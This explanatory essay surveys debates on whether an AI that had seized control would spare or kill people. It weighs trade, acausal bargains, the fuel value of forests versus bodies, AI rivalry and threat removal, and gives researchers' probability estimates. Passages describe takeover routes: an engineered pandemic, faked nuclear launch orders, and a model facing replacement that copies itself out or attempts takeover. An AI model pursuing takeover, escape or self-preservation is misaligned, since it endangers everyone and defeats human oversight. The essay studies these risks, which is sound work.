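Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. The trade saves Freedonia one hour and Sylvania five, even though Freedonia makes both foods faster.

Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but points out that it assumes both countries go on existing. Freedonia gains one hour from trading, but it would do better to invade if the invasion took one hour and seizing Sylvania's land saved it three. He compares this with Europeans arriving in the Americas, for whom the inhabitants' labour wasn't necessarily worth more than the land they lived on.

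The same comparison is possible for one person's food. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, the 45 kilowatts that solar panels could produce on an average person's share of cropland would be worth

45 × 8,766 × $0.05 ≈ $20,000 a year.

Trade alone would protect that cropland only if the average person, counting babies and the retired, did work worth more than $20,000 a year to the AI. The average person now produces less than that. The electricity would be worth less if the AI had plenty from other sources, but people's work might be worth less too.

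If factories made the food, much less valuable work would be enough to justify feeding people. A person who uses 100 watts eats food containing about $44 worth of energy a year. If a factory turned a tenth of its electricity into food, feeding that person would take about $440 worth of electricity a year. People in shelters might therefore still be worth employing after people on farms no longer were, but they would also have to be better value than machines running on the same power. Yudkowsky compares humanity's position to selling Bernard Arnault an Oreo cookie for $77. Arnault may value the cookie at more than $77, but he won't pay that much if he can get one more cheaply elsewhere.

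The economist Pascual Restrepo is more hopeful in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). According to *Google Strengthens Its Safety Framework*, a roundup of AI news, he assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work and finds that human labour keeps some value as long as computing power is limited. The roundup objects that this is true only if supporting people doesn't reduce the computing power available. That condition would not hold for an AI that could use a person's food, land or electricity to run more computers.

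Horses are the usual example of workers whose upkeep came to exceed their value. After cars arrived, many horses were no longer worth the cost of their hay, though they could pull carts as well as before. Yudkowsky points out that comparative advantage didn't keep them out of the glue factory. Soares points out that the remaining horses are alive because some people like having them around, and he takes this to show that an AI would have to care about us for us to survive. The example also supports Christiano's view, because a fairly mild liking among a minority of people was enough to keep horses in existence, though not to keep most of them alive.

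Soares says people keep cows partly because they don't yet know how to turn a cow's matter into something more useful. He thinks an AI would stop trading with you once it could rearrange your atoms into a better trading partner.

### Payment from elsewhere

Somebody else might pay the AI to keep people alive. In the simplest version, the AI could scan people's brains, store the scans, and later sell them to an alien civilisation that cared about us. Soares finds this plausible, though he thinks it has little to do with what people mean when they ask why an AI wouldn't leave them alone.

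Greenblatt also considers bargains between parties that never meet, called acausal trade. Each side predicts what the other would do and keeps its half of the deal because it expects the other to do the same. In a related idea, evidential cooperation in large worlds, an AI treats its own choice as evidence about what similar minds elsewhere will choose. If it is generous to beings that others care about, it can expect distant minds to be more generous to what it cares about.

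Christiano gives a version that is easier to put into numbers. People who had kept control of their own AIs, perhaps in some other part of a very large universe, could simulate AIs that wrongly believed they had taken over. They would reward any that treated their simulated humans kindly. An AI that had really taken over couldn't be sure it wasn't in such a simulation. If p is the probability that it is, r the reward, and f the cost of sparing people, both as fractions of a universe, then it gains by sparing them when, for small p,

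p × r > f.

Christiano says that people would give up much more than a billionth of a universe to survive. If the reward for sparing people is exactly a billionth and sparing them delays the AI by a month, the AI should spare them if p is above 1 in 60. If the delay is a year, p has to be above 1 in 5. If the reward is a thousandth of a universe and the delay is a month, p only has to be above 1 in 60 million. The threshold depends heavily on how generous the simulators are, and nobody has a good way to estimate that.

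Soares doubts that aliens would be generous to us in particular. He argues that they might spend their resources on a great many things, and it isn't clear why they would choose humans over giant gold obelisks. He also thinks that relying on the charity of aliens amounts to giving up on the problem. That is a reasonable objection to the strategy, but it doesn't affect how likely aliens are to spend resources on saving us.

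A commenter on Greenblatt's notes compared the argument to Pascal's wager with several gods who want different things. Some distant civilisations might reward the AI for letting people live freely, while others might prefer a frozen copy or a pleasant zoo. The AI wouldn't know who was out there when it had to decide, so it might store everyone as scans and trade them to whoever turned up. Greenblatt replied that it would be surprising if the civilisation offering the most wanted something that people considered as bad as death. The reader on Redwood's site was more doubtful, and thought the aliens would have to be kind in a very particular way to mind our extinction even if a trillion happy beings lived somewhere else.

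Greenblatt's later estimate is a 75 per cent chance that trade would give AIs enough incentive to keep people alive, provided that they care about bargains of this kind and nobody pays more for another outcome. Suppose those conditions hold. If this were independent of his 35 per cent for the AIs' own concern, the chance of at least one being present would be

1 − 0.65 × 0.25 ≈ 84 per cent.

But Greenblatt agrees that kindness in AIs and payment by distant civilisations are not independent reasons for sparing people. If people, after thinking about it, wouldn't bother to rescue other humans, that would be evidence against both. The combined chance is therefore lower than if they were independent, even on his own figures.

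### When a slight motive isn't enough

Greenblatt describes several situations in which an AI with a slight motive to spare people could still let them die. In his original notes, he gave these about a 20 per cent chance of mattering.

The AI might be impatient. Ord's figure for the loss from delay assumes that the AI doesn't mind whether it gets something now or later. Greenblatt says that a slight motive could fail if a month's delay lost the AI much more than a millionth of what it values. Very little impatience would be enough for that. An AI that valued things 1 per cent less for every year it had to wait would lose about one part in 1,200 from a month's delay, or 50 million times as much as it would from the galaxies passing out of reach. People usually discount the future more steeply than that.

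Greenblatt points out that an impatient AI would also have less reason to take over, because much of the value might be gone by the time it won. It would be more willing to accept a deal with people instead.

Several AIs might also be racing one another. Christiano stresses that the AIs would lose almost nothing as a group by delaying a few days, but that one AI delaying alone can lose a great deal to its rivals. Suppose two equal AIs each double their industry every three weeks, and one stops for a month to build shelters. The other's industry would then be about 2.7 times as large, and the kinder AI's share of the total would fall from a half to about 27 per cent. Even if industry doubled only once a year, that share would fall by more than one percentage point. Only quite a strong concern for people would justify losses like these. The AIs could avoid them by agreeing to pause together.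 A commenter on Soares's essay thought that AIs would be good at striking such deals but might forget to include humanity in the negotiations.

Finally, the AI might neglect to spare people. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations are very bad at acting on tiny priorities unrelated to the rest of their work, even when doing so would take few resources. Keeping eight billion people alive would involve a long series of decisions, and the AI could drop the plan at any of them. If it had a 99 per cent chance of sticking to the plan at each of 500 steps, it would complete the plan less than 1 per cent of the time. But an AI managing an enormous industrial expansion might handle small tasks better than a human organisation does, and it could give this one to a subordinate AI that did nothing else. Greenblatt thinks neglect is plausible but unlikely.

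The AI could also have many other small priorities and still lose little by sparing people. If it cared about a thousand things as much as it cared about people, and each required a separate month's delay, it would lose less than one part in 50 million by satisfying them all. It would need about 600 million such priorities before they used up 1 per cent of its resources. Competing priorities are therefore a serious problem mainly if the AI assigns people a fixed value, since even one better use for a galaxy could outweigh that value.

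## How useful living matter would be to an AI still confined to Earth

Turchin concluded that human bodies are worth almost nothing to an AI by comparing them with the mass of whole planets, but he conceded that his argument might fail for an early AI that can't yet reach planets such as Jupiter. The Earth's surface would then be its nearest supply of atoms, and he thought organic matter would be its best source of carbon and energy. An AI that didn't care about people might build up its first industry faster. He expected the value of human atoms to fall quickly as the AI grew more capable, but he didn't calculate how quickly.

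Turchin took the point about organic matter from *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas. The paper is about grey goo, the danger that microscopic robots could eat the living world and turn it into copies of themselves. Freitas wrote that for robots made mostly of diamond-like carbon, living matter would be "a valuable ore to be mined for carbon and energy". They would have reason to prefer it to rock because it is about 23 per cent carbon by weight, compared with about 0.03 per cent for the Earth's crust. It is also a fuel, whereas most rock has already combined with all the oxygen it can.

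Freitas estimates that an average square metre of land carries about 10 kilograms of living matter, which would release 10⁸ joules. Sunlight gives the same square metre at most 10⁷ joules in an eight-hour day. Soares repeats this ratio of ten to one in *But why would the AI kill us?*, though he says he is going from memory and hasn't done the calculation for years. He argues that the extra energy could speed up an AI's thinking or its spacecraft, allowing the AI to get to some galaxies before they passed out of reach.

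But an AI could burn a forest only once. In ten days, sunlight delivers as much energy to a square metre of ground as burning everything that grew there would release, and the sunlight continues after that. The ratio is a good reason to expect an AI to want living matter early on, but we can't infer much from it about what the AI would want a few years later.

### The energy in the living world

Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018) combined hundreds of studies in *The biomass distribution on Earth* and estimated that all living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. Plants account for 450 billion tonnes and people for 0.06 billion, slightly more than termites. The total could be wrong by a factor of 1.7, mostly because the number of bacteria living deep underground is so uncertain.

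Human bodies make up about one part in 9,000 of Earth's living matter, or roughly a hundredth of one per cent. That is more than 500 billion times their share of the planets' mass, but still a very small part of the living matter available to an AI confined to Earth.

Dry living matter weighs about twice as much as the carbon in it, and Freitas gives wood an energy content of 19 million joules per kilogram. If all living matter burned like wood, it would release

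5.5 × 10¹⁴ kilograms × 2 × 1.9 × 10⁷ joules per kilogram ≈ 2 × 10²² joules.

*Human domination of the biosphere* (Schramski, Gattie and Brown, 2015) describes living matter and fossil fuels as a battery that sunlight charged over evolutionary time. According to Resilience's *The Earth's Battery Is Running Low*, living matter held 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon in Roman times, equivalent to about 3.5 × 10²² joules. At the same energy per tonne, today's 550 billion tonnes would hold roughly 1.9 × 10²² joules.

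Freitas arrived at 10²³ joules, five times as much. He assumed twice as much carbon, and he also seems to have multiplied the weight of fresh living matter, including its water, by the energy content of dry wood. His figure per square metre is much closer to the one derived from the census, which lists 470 billion tonnes of carbon on land, or about 1.2 × 10⁸ joules per square metre.

The world's energy supply passed 6 × 10²⁰ joules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). Living matter therefore holds about 33 years' worth. Compared with sunlight it is much less impressive, since the whole Earth intercepts that much energy in 32 hours. (A square metre of land can still hold ten days' worth, because oceans cover most of the planet and contain very little life, and because Freitas counted only the visible light that reaches the ground.)

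### Other fuels, and a growing power supply

An AI that had taken over the world would also have its coal mines and oil wells. *Do Bio-Ethanol and Synthetic Ethanol Produced from Air-Captured CO2 Have the Same Degree of “Greenness” and Relevance to “Fossil C”?* lists 607 billion tonnes of carbon in coal and 167 billion each in oil and natural gas. At typical energy contents, burning all of this would release about 4 × 10²² joules, twice as much as burning everything alive. The fossil total could be far larger, since Freitas estimates that coal alone contains 10,000 to 20,000 billion tonnes of carbon, including undiscovered deposits.

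The energy available from nuclear fuel depends heavily on the type of reactor. Geologists have identified about 8 million tonnes of recoverable uranium. Today's reactors would get only about 4 × 10²¹ joules from it, a fifth of the energy in living matter, because they extract less than 1 per cent of the energy uranium can release. Reactors that split all of it would get about 6 × 10²³ joules. If the AI could also build working fusion power stations, the deuterium (heavy hydrogen) in seawater could meet the world's current energy use for longer than the Sun will last.

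The table shows how long each stock would last at today's rate of energy use and at 600 times that rate, the level at which waste heat would warm the Earth by about 7 degrees.

| Stock | Energy in joules | At today's use | At 600 times today's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| All human bodies | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ | 2 days | 5 minutes |
| All living matter | 2 × 10²² | 33 years | 20 days |
| Known coal, oil and gas | 4 × 10²² | 70 years | 6 weeks |
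| Known uranium, fully split | 6 × 10²³ | 1,000 years | 20 months |
| Deuterium in the oceans | 1.5 × 10³¹ | 25 billion years | 40 million years |

Living matter could quickly become less useful. If industry started at today's level and doubled its power supply every year, it would take about four and a half years to use as much energy as all living matter contains, and a little more than nine years to reach the level in the last column.

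Christiano, replying to *But why would the AI kill us?*, accepted that an AI could develop slightly faster by harvesting the biosphere, but called this a rounding error compared with the delay of perhaps a month from keeping the Earth livable. He seems to be right about bodies, but he may be understating the gain from living matter as a whole. Twenty days of energy at the higher level isn't small compared with a month, and an AI that burned the forests earlier, when energy was scarcer, might gain more. It would gain less if it was waiting for factories or chips rather than energy.

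### Carbon for building

Living matter looks less special as a source of carbon. The air holds about 750 billion tonnes of carbon, more than all living things contain, and Freitas estimates that the oceans hold 38,000 billion tonnes as dissolved carbon dioxide. An AI would need energy to concentrate the carbon from either source, since a kilogram of seawater contains only about 0.03 grams. Coal would not need concentrating because it is mostly carbon, and people have already dug the mines.

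Turchin's concession that organic matter would be the best early source of carbon and energy is too generous, at least for an AI that inherits human industry. It fits small robots that have to live off whatever they land on. Freitas doubted that such robots could grow much on petroleum deep underground, where they would have no oxygen to burn it with, but an AI that owned the oil wells could bring the petroleum to the surface. Turchin himself suggested in discussion that the Pacific and the minerals on its floor might be enough to get an AI started without much damage to living things.

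### Could machines live on living matter?

Nobody has built a robot that can turn a forest into copies of itself. The chemist Richard Smalley doubted that machines could ever assemble things atom by atom. Freitas thought they could, but he expected robots that could consume every kind of living matter to be hard to design and very unlikely to appear by accident. He guessed that the simplest such robot would need about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. The fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes, and each kind can digest only a few foods.

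Energy would run short before carbon did. Freitas assumes that making a kilogram of robot takes about 100 million joules. The living matter on an average square metre contains more than two kilograms of carbon but would supply only enough energy to make one kilogram of robot. The robots would need another source of power, probably sunlight, to use the rest of the carbon. They could also run short of sulphur. The designs he considered contain so much of it that collecting enough could make copying up to 41 times slower.

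The robots' own heat would also slow them down. Freitas calculates that they would take 20 months to consume the biosphere if they kept global warming to about 4 degrees. If they let the average temperature rise to 27°C, they could consume most of it in about seven months. They could work faster at higher temperatures, until the heat began to boil or burn the biomass they were consuming.

The programmer Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, objected that these times depend almost entirely on the assumed 100 million joules per kilogram. At 10 million, the seven months would shrink to about three weeks. This is a good objection, and Freitas himself reports a theoretical estimate as low as 0.1 million. Finney also argued that plants do better than 100 million, because Freitas says they lose only 38 million joules per kilogram of carbon they take in. That comparison is probably mistaken. Dry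 wood is about half carbon and holds 19 million joules per kilogram, or 38 million per kilogram of carbon. The 38 million therefore appears to be the energy plants store, not the much greater energy they lose in storing it.

Robots that could do all this might not need living matter for long. Freitas also considers machines he calls grey lichens, which would make themselves out of rock and run on sunlight. If they covered all the world's land and worked at 30 per cent efficiency, they would collect about 6 × 10¹⁵ watts. At that rate, they would take 39 days to collect as much energy as all living matter contains. They would also block sunlight from the plants underneath, which would die even if the machines did not consume them.

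An AI could get energy from wood without any of this technology, since ordinary forestry machines can cut it and power stations already burn it. If the doubts about grey goo are right, an AI would strip the living world more slowly, but it could still use the wood.

### Trees and people

According to *The Woody Planet*, forests store close to 80 per cent of all living matter and there are 3.04 trillion trees. That is nearly 370 trees for every person. The average tree contains about 200 kilograms of dry wood, which holds as much energy as nearly nine human bodies. Trees would also be easier to collect than people, because they don't move and usually grow close together.

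People are spread much more thinly. Averaged over all land, their bodies come to less than 3 grams per square metre, compared with Freitas's figure of 10 kilograms for living matter. Even a very crowded city, with 40,000 people per square kilometre, has only about 2 kilograms of human bodies per square metre.

A lorry could carry a human body 100 kilometres on energy equal to perhaps 2 per cent of the heat the body would release when burned, so transport alone wouldn't make bodies useless as fuel. Finding, catching and handling people one at a time would be harder, and an AI with a limited number of machines would get more energy by sending the machines to harvest the nearest woodland.

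Human bodies would probably be of little use as fuel, even to an AI with a single furnace that produced a billion watts of heat. All human bodies together would keep the furnace running for more than a century, but one year's fuel would take 69 million people, or the vegetation from about 315 square kilometres of average land. An AI with only one furnace could hardly collect 69 million people, and one that could would presumably have access to much more energy already.

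The case for taking forests is stronger. Wood would be a useful fuel for an AI with roughly today's power supply, especially where coal was scarce, and it might speed up the AI's first few years of growth. The usable stock is only the part above ground, which Bar-On and colleagues estimate at 320 billion tonnes of carbon, or about 20 years of today's energy use. Burning the forests would do people serious harm, though an AI could leave the crops, which make up only about 2 per cent of plant matter.

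Soil is a worse fuel than wood. The top metre contains roughly 1,500 billion tonnes of carbon, nearly three times as much as all living things contain, but it is mixed with so much sand and clay that an AI would have to dig up more than a tonne of soil to get 10 kilograms of carbon. An AI would have better reason to want the ground for its silicon and metals, or as a site for solar panels.

None of this makes human bodies much more useful. While energy was scarce, the AI would have trees, coal and oil to collect first. By the time it had used those up, its industry could be so large that all human bodies together would power it for only a few minutes.

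## Reasons to kill people that do not depend on their matter

An AI that had taken over could kill people by covering their farmland or overheating the planet, even if human bodies contained nothing a machine could use. It might also want people dead for reasons that have little to do with resources. For example, they could build something that threatened it, or its training could have left it with a dislike of them.

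### A second superintelligence

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI would have enough reason to kill people even if it had no use for their energy. People who have built one superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses humans at everything, could build another, and the second might be able to threaten the first even if people alone could not. Soares thinks the AI would find it easier to take people apart than to secure everything it owned against a rival. He thinks killing people would also be easier than monitoring them, because they would keep trying to outwit the surveillance.

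MIRI's *The Problem*, an introduction to extinction risk from AI published online in February 2025, also argues that an AI would probably get rid of every possible rival for good if it had an easy way to do so.

Under the rule that an AI takes a resource if g > c + k, the threat makes k negative because the AI prefers a world without people. The AI could then kill them even if their matter had no value (g = 0).

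A commenter on Soares's essay replied that a powerful AI could police people by having several superintelligent AIs watch each person and run the person's home, on an amount of power that isn't large compared with what a human body uses. Even if this policing used ten times the 800 gigawatts that all human bodies run on, it would take only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the Sun's output. Christiano made a similar point about threats from people in general. He thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could devote much less than a trillionth of its resources to security and have much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of people seriously inconveniencing it.

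This reply is good for an AI with a Dyson swarm but much weaker for an AI that has only today's industry. Ten times 800 gigawatts is about 40 per cent of all the energy people now use. A top-end AI chip draws roughly a kilowatt, so that much power would run one chip per person, which is probably far too little for a superintelligence. The AI would also have to make the eight billion chips.

Hardly anyone is in a position to build a superintelligence, because the work takes huge data centres and chips from a small number of factories. An AI that seized those could watch everyone else much less closely. That would deal with the particular danger Soares describes, but it wouldn't stop people from firing missiles or sabotaging power lines, which might matter a great deal to an AI that had only just taken over.

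### Christiano's ranking

Christiano thinks it is about 50 per cent likely that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths. In his reply to Soares, he gives four ways this could happen:

- Powerful AIs fight one another, and people die because the AIs are rushing to expand or seizing what people own.
- Weak AIs kill people in the course of taking over.
- AIs have preferences that conflict with human survival.
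- AIs don't care about people at all and kill them incidentally for resources.

Christiano takes the danger of mass death very seriously, and considers conflict between AIs the most likely cause. He thinks the least likely cause is the indifferent use of resources, which is the case in Yudkowsky's sentence about atoms.

### War between AIs

Conflict matters so much because it makes even short delays harmful to an AI. An AI with no rivals could wait three days for almost any reason, since at Ord's rate it would lose only about one part in 600 billion of what it could eventually reach. But if two equal AIs are doubling their industry every three weeks and one stops growing for three days, the other ends up about 10 per cent larger.

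A 10 per cent advantage can be enough to win a war outright. During the First World War, the engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out a simple model of combat in which each side destroys the other's forces at a rate proportional to its own numbers. If the weapons are equally good, the side that starts 10 per cent larger wipes out the other and still has more than 40 per cent of its own force. Real wars are far messier, but if the winner takes everything, three days could decide which AI gets the galaxies, even though the number available would barely change.

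An AI in that position would have a strong reason to take what people control. If it had twice the power supply that people use today, seizing theirs would increase its supply by half. Even an AI that would otherwise have given people a star might do this, because it couldn't give them one if it lost the war. It would want the power stations and factories, but people's bodies would still be nearly useless to it.

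Soares answered that he doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly. If he is right, Christiano's main reason is much weaker, but so is Soares's own argument about rivals, since an AI that dominant would have little to fear from people. MIRI says that even an AI too powerful to see people as a threat would probably wipe them out as a side effect of building.

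In the same discussion, a commenter thought there could well be several competing AIs but expected them to cooperate in taking power from humans. The commenter compared them to the colonial powers, which conquered other peoples while constantly fighting one another.

### An AI that is only slightly stronger than people

Christiano suggests that weak AIs might threaten people to make them back down, and then carry out the threats. It might also be that the AIs couldn't be sure of their own safety while people were alive.

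A commenter on Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research thought the most likely route to extinction by far was an AI killing people to remove threats to its plan. The commenter argued that an AI only a little smarter than humanity as a whole would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and competing AIs. Releasing an engineered virus once there were enough robots to keep industry going would make the rest of its plan much simpler.

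The condition about robots matters because, as Neyer argued, an AI that still needs people to repair its data centres would damage itself by killing them. This reason could therefore lead to extinction only while the AI no longer needs people but is still too weak to ignore them. That period might be short if the AI's industry was doubling every few weeks, or might never occur if the AI became secure before it had enough robots.

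Greenblatt gives another reason to doubt that an AI would kill nearly everyone at this stage. Human coups usually kill only a small part of the population, and he thinks the best strategy for an AI may often be similar. Killing people early would provoke a stronger response, and an AI that was quietly gaining control could wait. He notes that in AI 2027, killing people at the end made almost no difference to the AIs' chances of success, and killing them earlier would have hurt those chances. He also asks whether an AI that had killed 30 per cent of people would gain much by killing 90 per cent. Keeping people alive could even be useful for a while if some were its allies.

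Commenters replied that coup leaders need people to govern, whereas AIs don't. Greenblatt mentioned countries that live off minerals, whose rulers need very few of their citizens. Somebody answered that those rulers still have to sell the minerals, and that sanctions could stop them if they committed mass murder. An AI taking over the whole world would have no customers to lose. This seems right, and it makes coups a fairly poor comparison, but the point about provoking a response doesn't depend on that comparison.

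Another commenter worried that an AI could start a nuclear war by breaking into military software or faking a launch order, then rebuild with whatever robots and factories were left. If several AIs were competing, each might try such a risky plan before another did. Greenblatt guessed that such a war would kill less than a quarter of humanity, and the commenter agreed that his own information about nuclear winter was probably out of date.

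Even AIs that fail to take over could kill many people. Greenblatt thinks this is more likely if there are many rogue AIs in different situations, since one of them might benefit from a pandemic even if most wouldn't. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2025, adds that companies usually replace their models fairly soon. A model that expected to be gone within a year might attempt a takeover despite poor odds, probably by violence or the threat of it. One that had copied itself out of the company's control could wait, and might not need violence.

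### Preferences that conflict with survival

An AI might care about something that happened to require people's deaths. Christiano's examples include an AI that wants to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre, one too impatient to delay its expansion, and one that doesn't like humans very much. Only the impatient one might be indifferent to humans in the sense relevant to the argument about atoms.

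Greenblatt suggests that such preferences could come from training, because people feature heavily in what AIs learn from. An AI might want to change people in ways they would consider as bad as death. He thinks this is unlikely, since an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the humans now alive. He adds that an AI could harm people to threaten somebody who cared about them, and that this harm might be worse than death.

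A commenter thought Greenblatt was too quick to set these motives aside. The commenter argued that an AI that acts on very small preferences might slightly prefer to make the Earth beautiful, save its ecosystems or cure cancer, and might do so in a way that killed everyone. Greenblatt replied that an AI could keep people alive with fairly few resources while doing something else with the planet.

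### Greenblatt's estimates

In the notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt puts probabilities on three causes of death. All of them assume that AIs have already taken over.

| Cause | Chance of mass death | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| Takeover itself | no figure; 25% of people die on average | 5% |
| Active motives to kill or alter people | 8% | 4% |

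Greenblatt defines extinction as AIs causing the death of every human within 300 years of taking over. The chances of mass death include extinction. The figures for takeover apply only if industrial expansion hasn't already caused extinction.

The 25 per cent for industrial expansion comes from his view of slight motives. He gives an 85 per cent chance that AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20 per cent chance that this wouldn't be enough. He lowers the 20 per cent to about 15, because there is perhaps a 30 per cent chance that AIs would care much more than slightly. The chance that people are safe from expansion is then

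0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 72 per cent,

which leaves 28 per cent. He rounds this down to about 25 because some AIs might not want to expand quickly.

If the three causes were independent, the overall chance of extinction would be

1 − 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.96 ≈ 22 per cent.

Simply adding the three figures gives 24, and Greenblatt says about 25. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he estimates that about 35 per cent of people die, so the expected share of deaths is

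0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 51 per cent.

He rounds this to 50 per cent. This is an average of cases where everyone dies and cases where hardly anyone does, so it doesn't mean that half of humanity would probably die.

These figures would hardly change if bodies were worthless as matter. The damage from expansion comes mostly from boiled oceans, a ruined biosphere and people being in the way. Without industrial expansion, takeover and active motives would still give a 9 per cent chance of extinction and kill about 30 per cent of people on average.

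All these numbers are judgements, since nobody has observed an AI takeover, and Greenblatt's own estimates have changed a lot. In the discussion under Soares's essay, he first gave a 50 per cent chance that AIs would kill more than 99 per cent of people after a takeover. He later said it felt more like a third, then lowered it to 20 per cent in a further edit. After publishing the notes, he became more pessimistic again and, in a comment, raised his figure for mass death caused by expansion from 25 to 35 per cent. He put the chance of something effectively like extinction at 25 per cent, and said that uncertainty about what should count as extinction explained much of the change.

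### Other estimates

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon. This estimate doesn't assume a takeover, but MIRI expects extinction to happen through one, so its estimate for extinction after a takeover must be at least as high.

Most of the gap between 90 per cent and Greenblatt's 25 can come from a single input. Let s be the chance that AIs have at least a slight motive to spare people. On Greenblatt's reasoning, before his final rounding, the chance of mass death from industrial expansion is

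1 − 0.85 × s.

With his s of 85 per cent, the result is 28 per cent. A reader who accepted the notes' reasoning couldn't put s above 10 to 15 per cent, which gives a result of around 90 per cent. Soares thinks an AI probably wouldn't care about us, so he would presumably choose a low s too. The two sides could agree about everything physical, including how little a body is worth, and still get results that differ this much.

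Soares and Greenblatt also differ over what counts as death. Soares isn't highly confident that humanity gets no future, since the AI might, for example, leave us a computer made from an asteroid. But he thinks every plausible future for humanity involves something he would call death, whereas Greenblatt counts some uploads as survival.

*Quick polls on AGI doom* asked for the chance of a mass loss of life given artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do whatever people can. The median answer was 15 per cent, from only 12 people. The median was also 15 per cent for people losing control without mass deaths, though at most seven people answered that question. Taken at face value, these answers suggest that about half of the bad outcomes would involve mass death, which is close to Christiano's view. But they are very weak evidence, because the few respondents were volunteers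 on a forum where many people already worry about AI, and none of them was asked to assume a takeover.

Greenblatt doubts that anyone should act differently if the expected share of deaths is 25 per cent rather than 90. Christiano says the chance of billions of deaths is unacceptable whether it is 10, 50 or 90 per cent. A commenter on Soares's essay thought the difference mattered more, because most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. The commenter argued that if death is not nearly certain, telling people it is would be misleading, just as it would be for climate activists to claim that missing the next emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares denied misleading anyone, saying his essay was only about what an indifferent AI would do.
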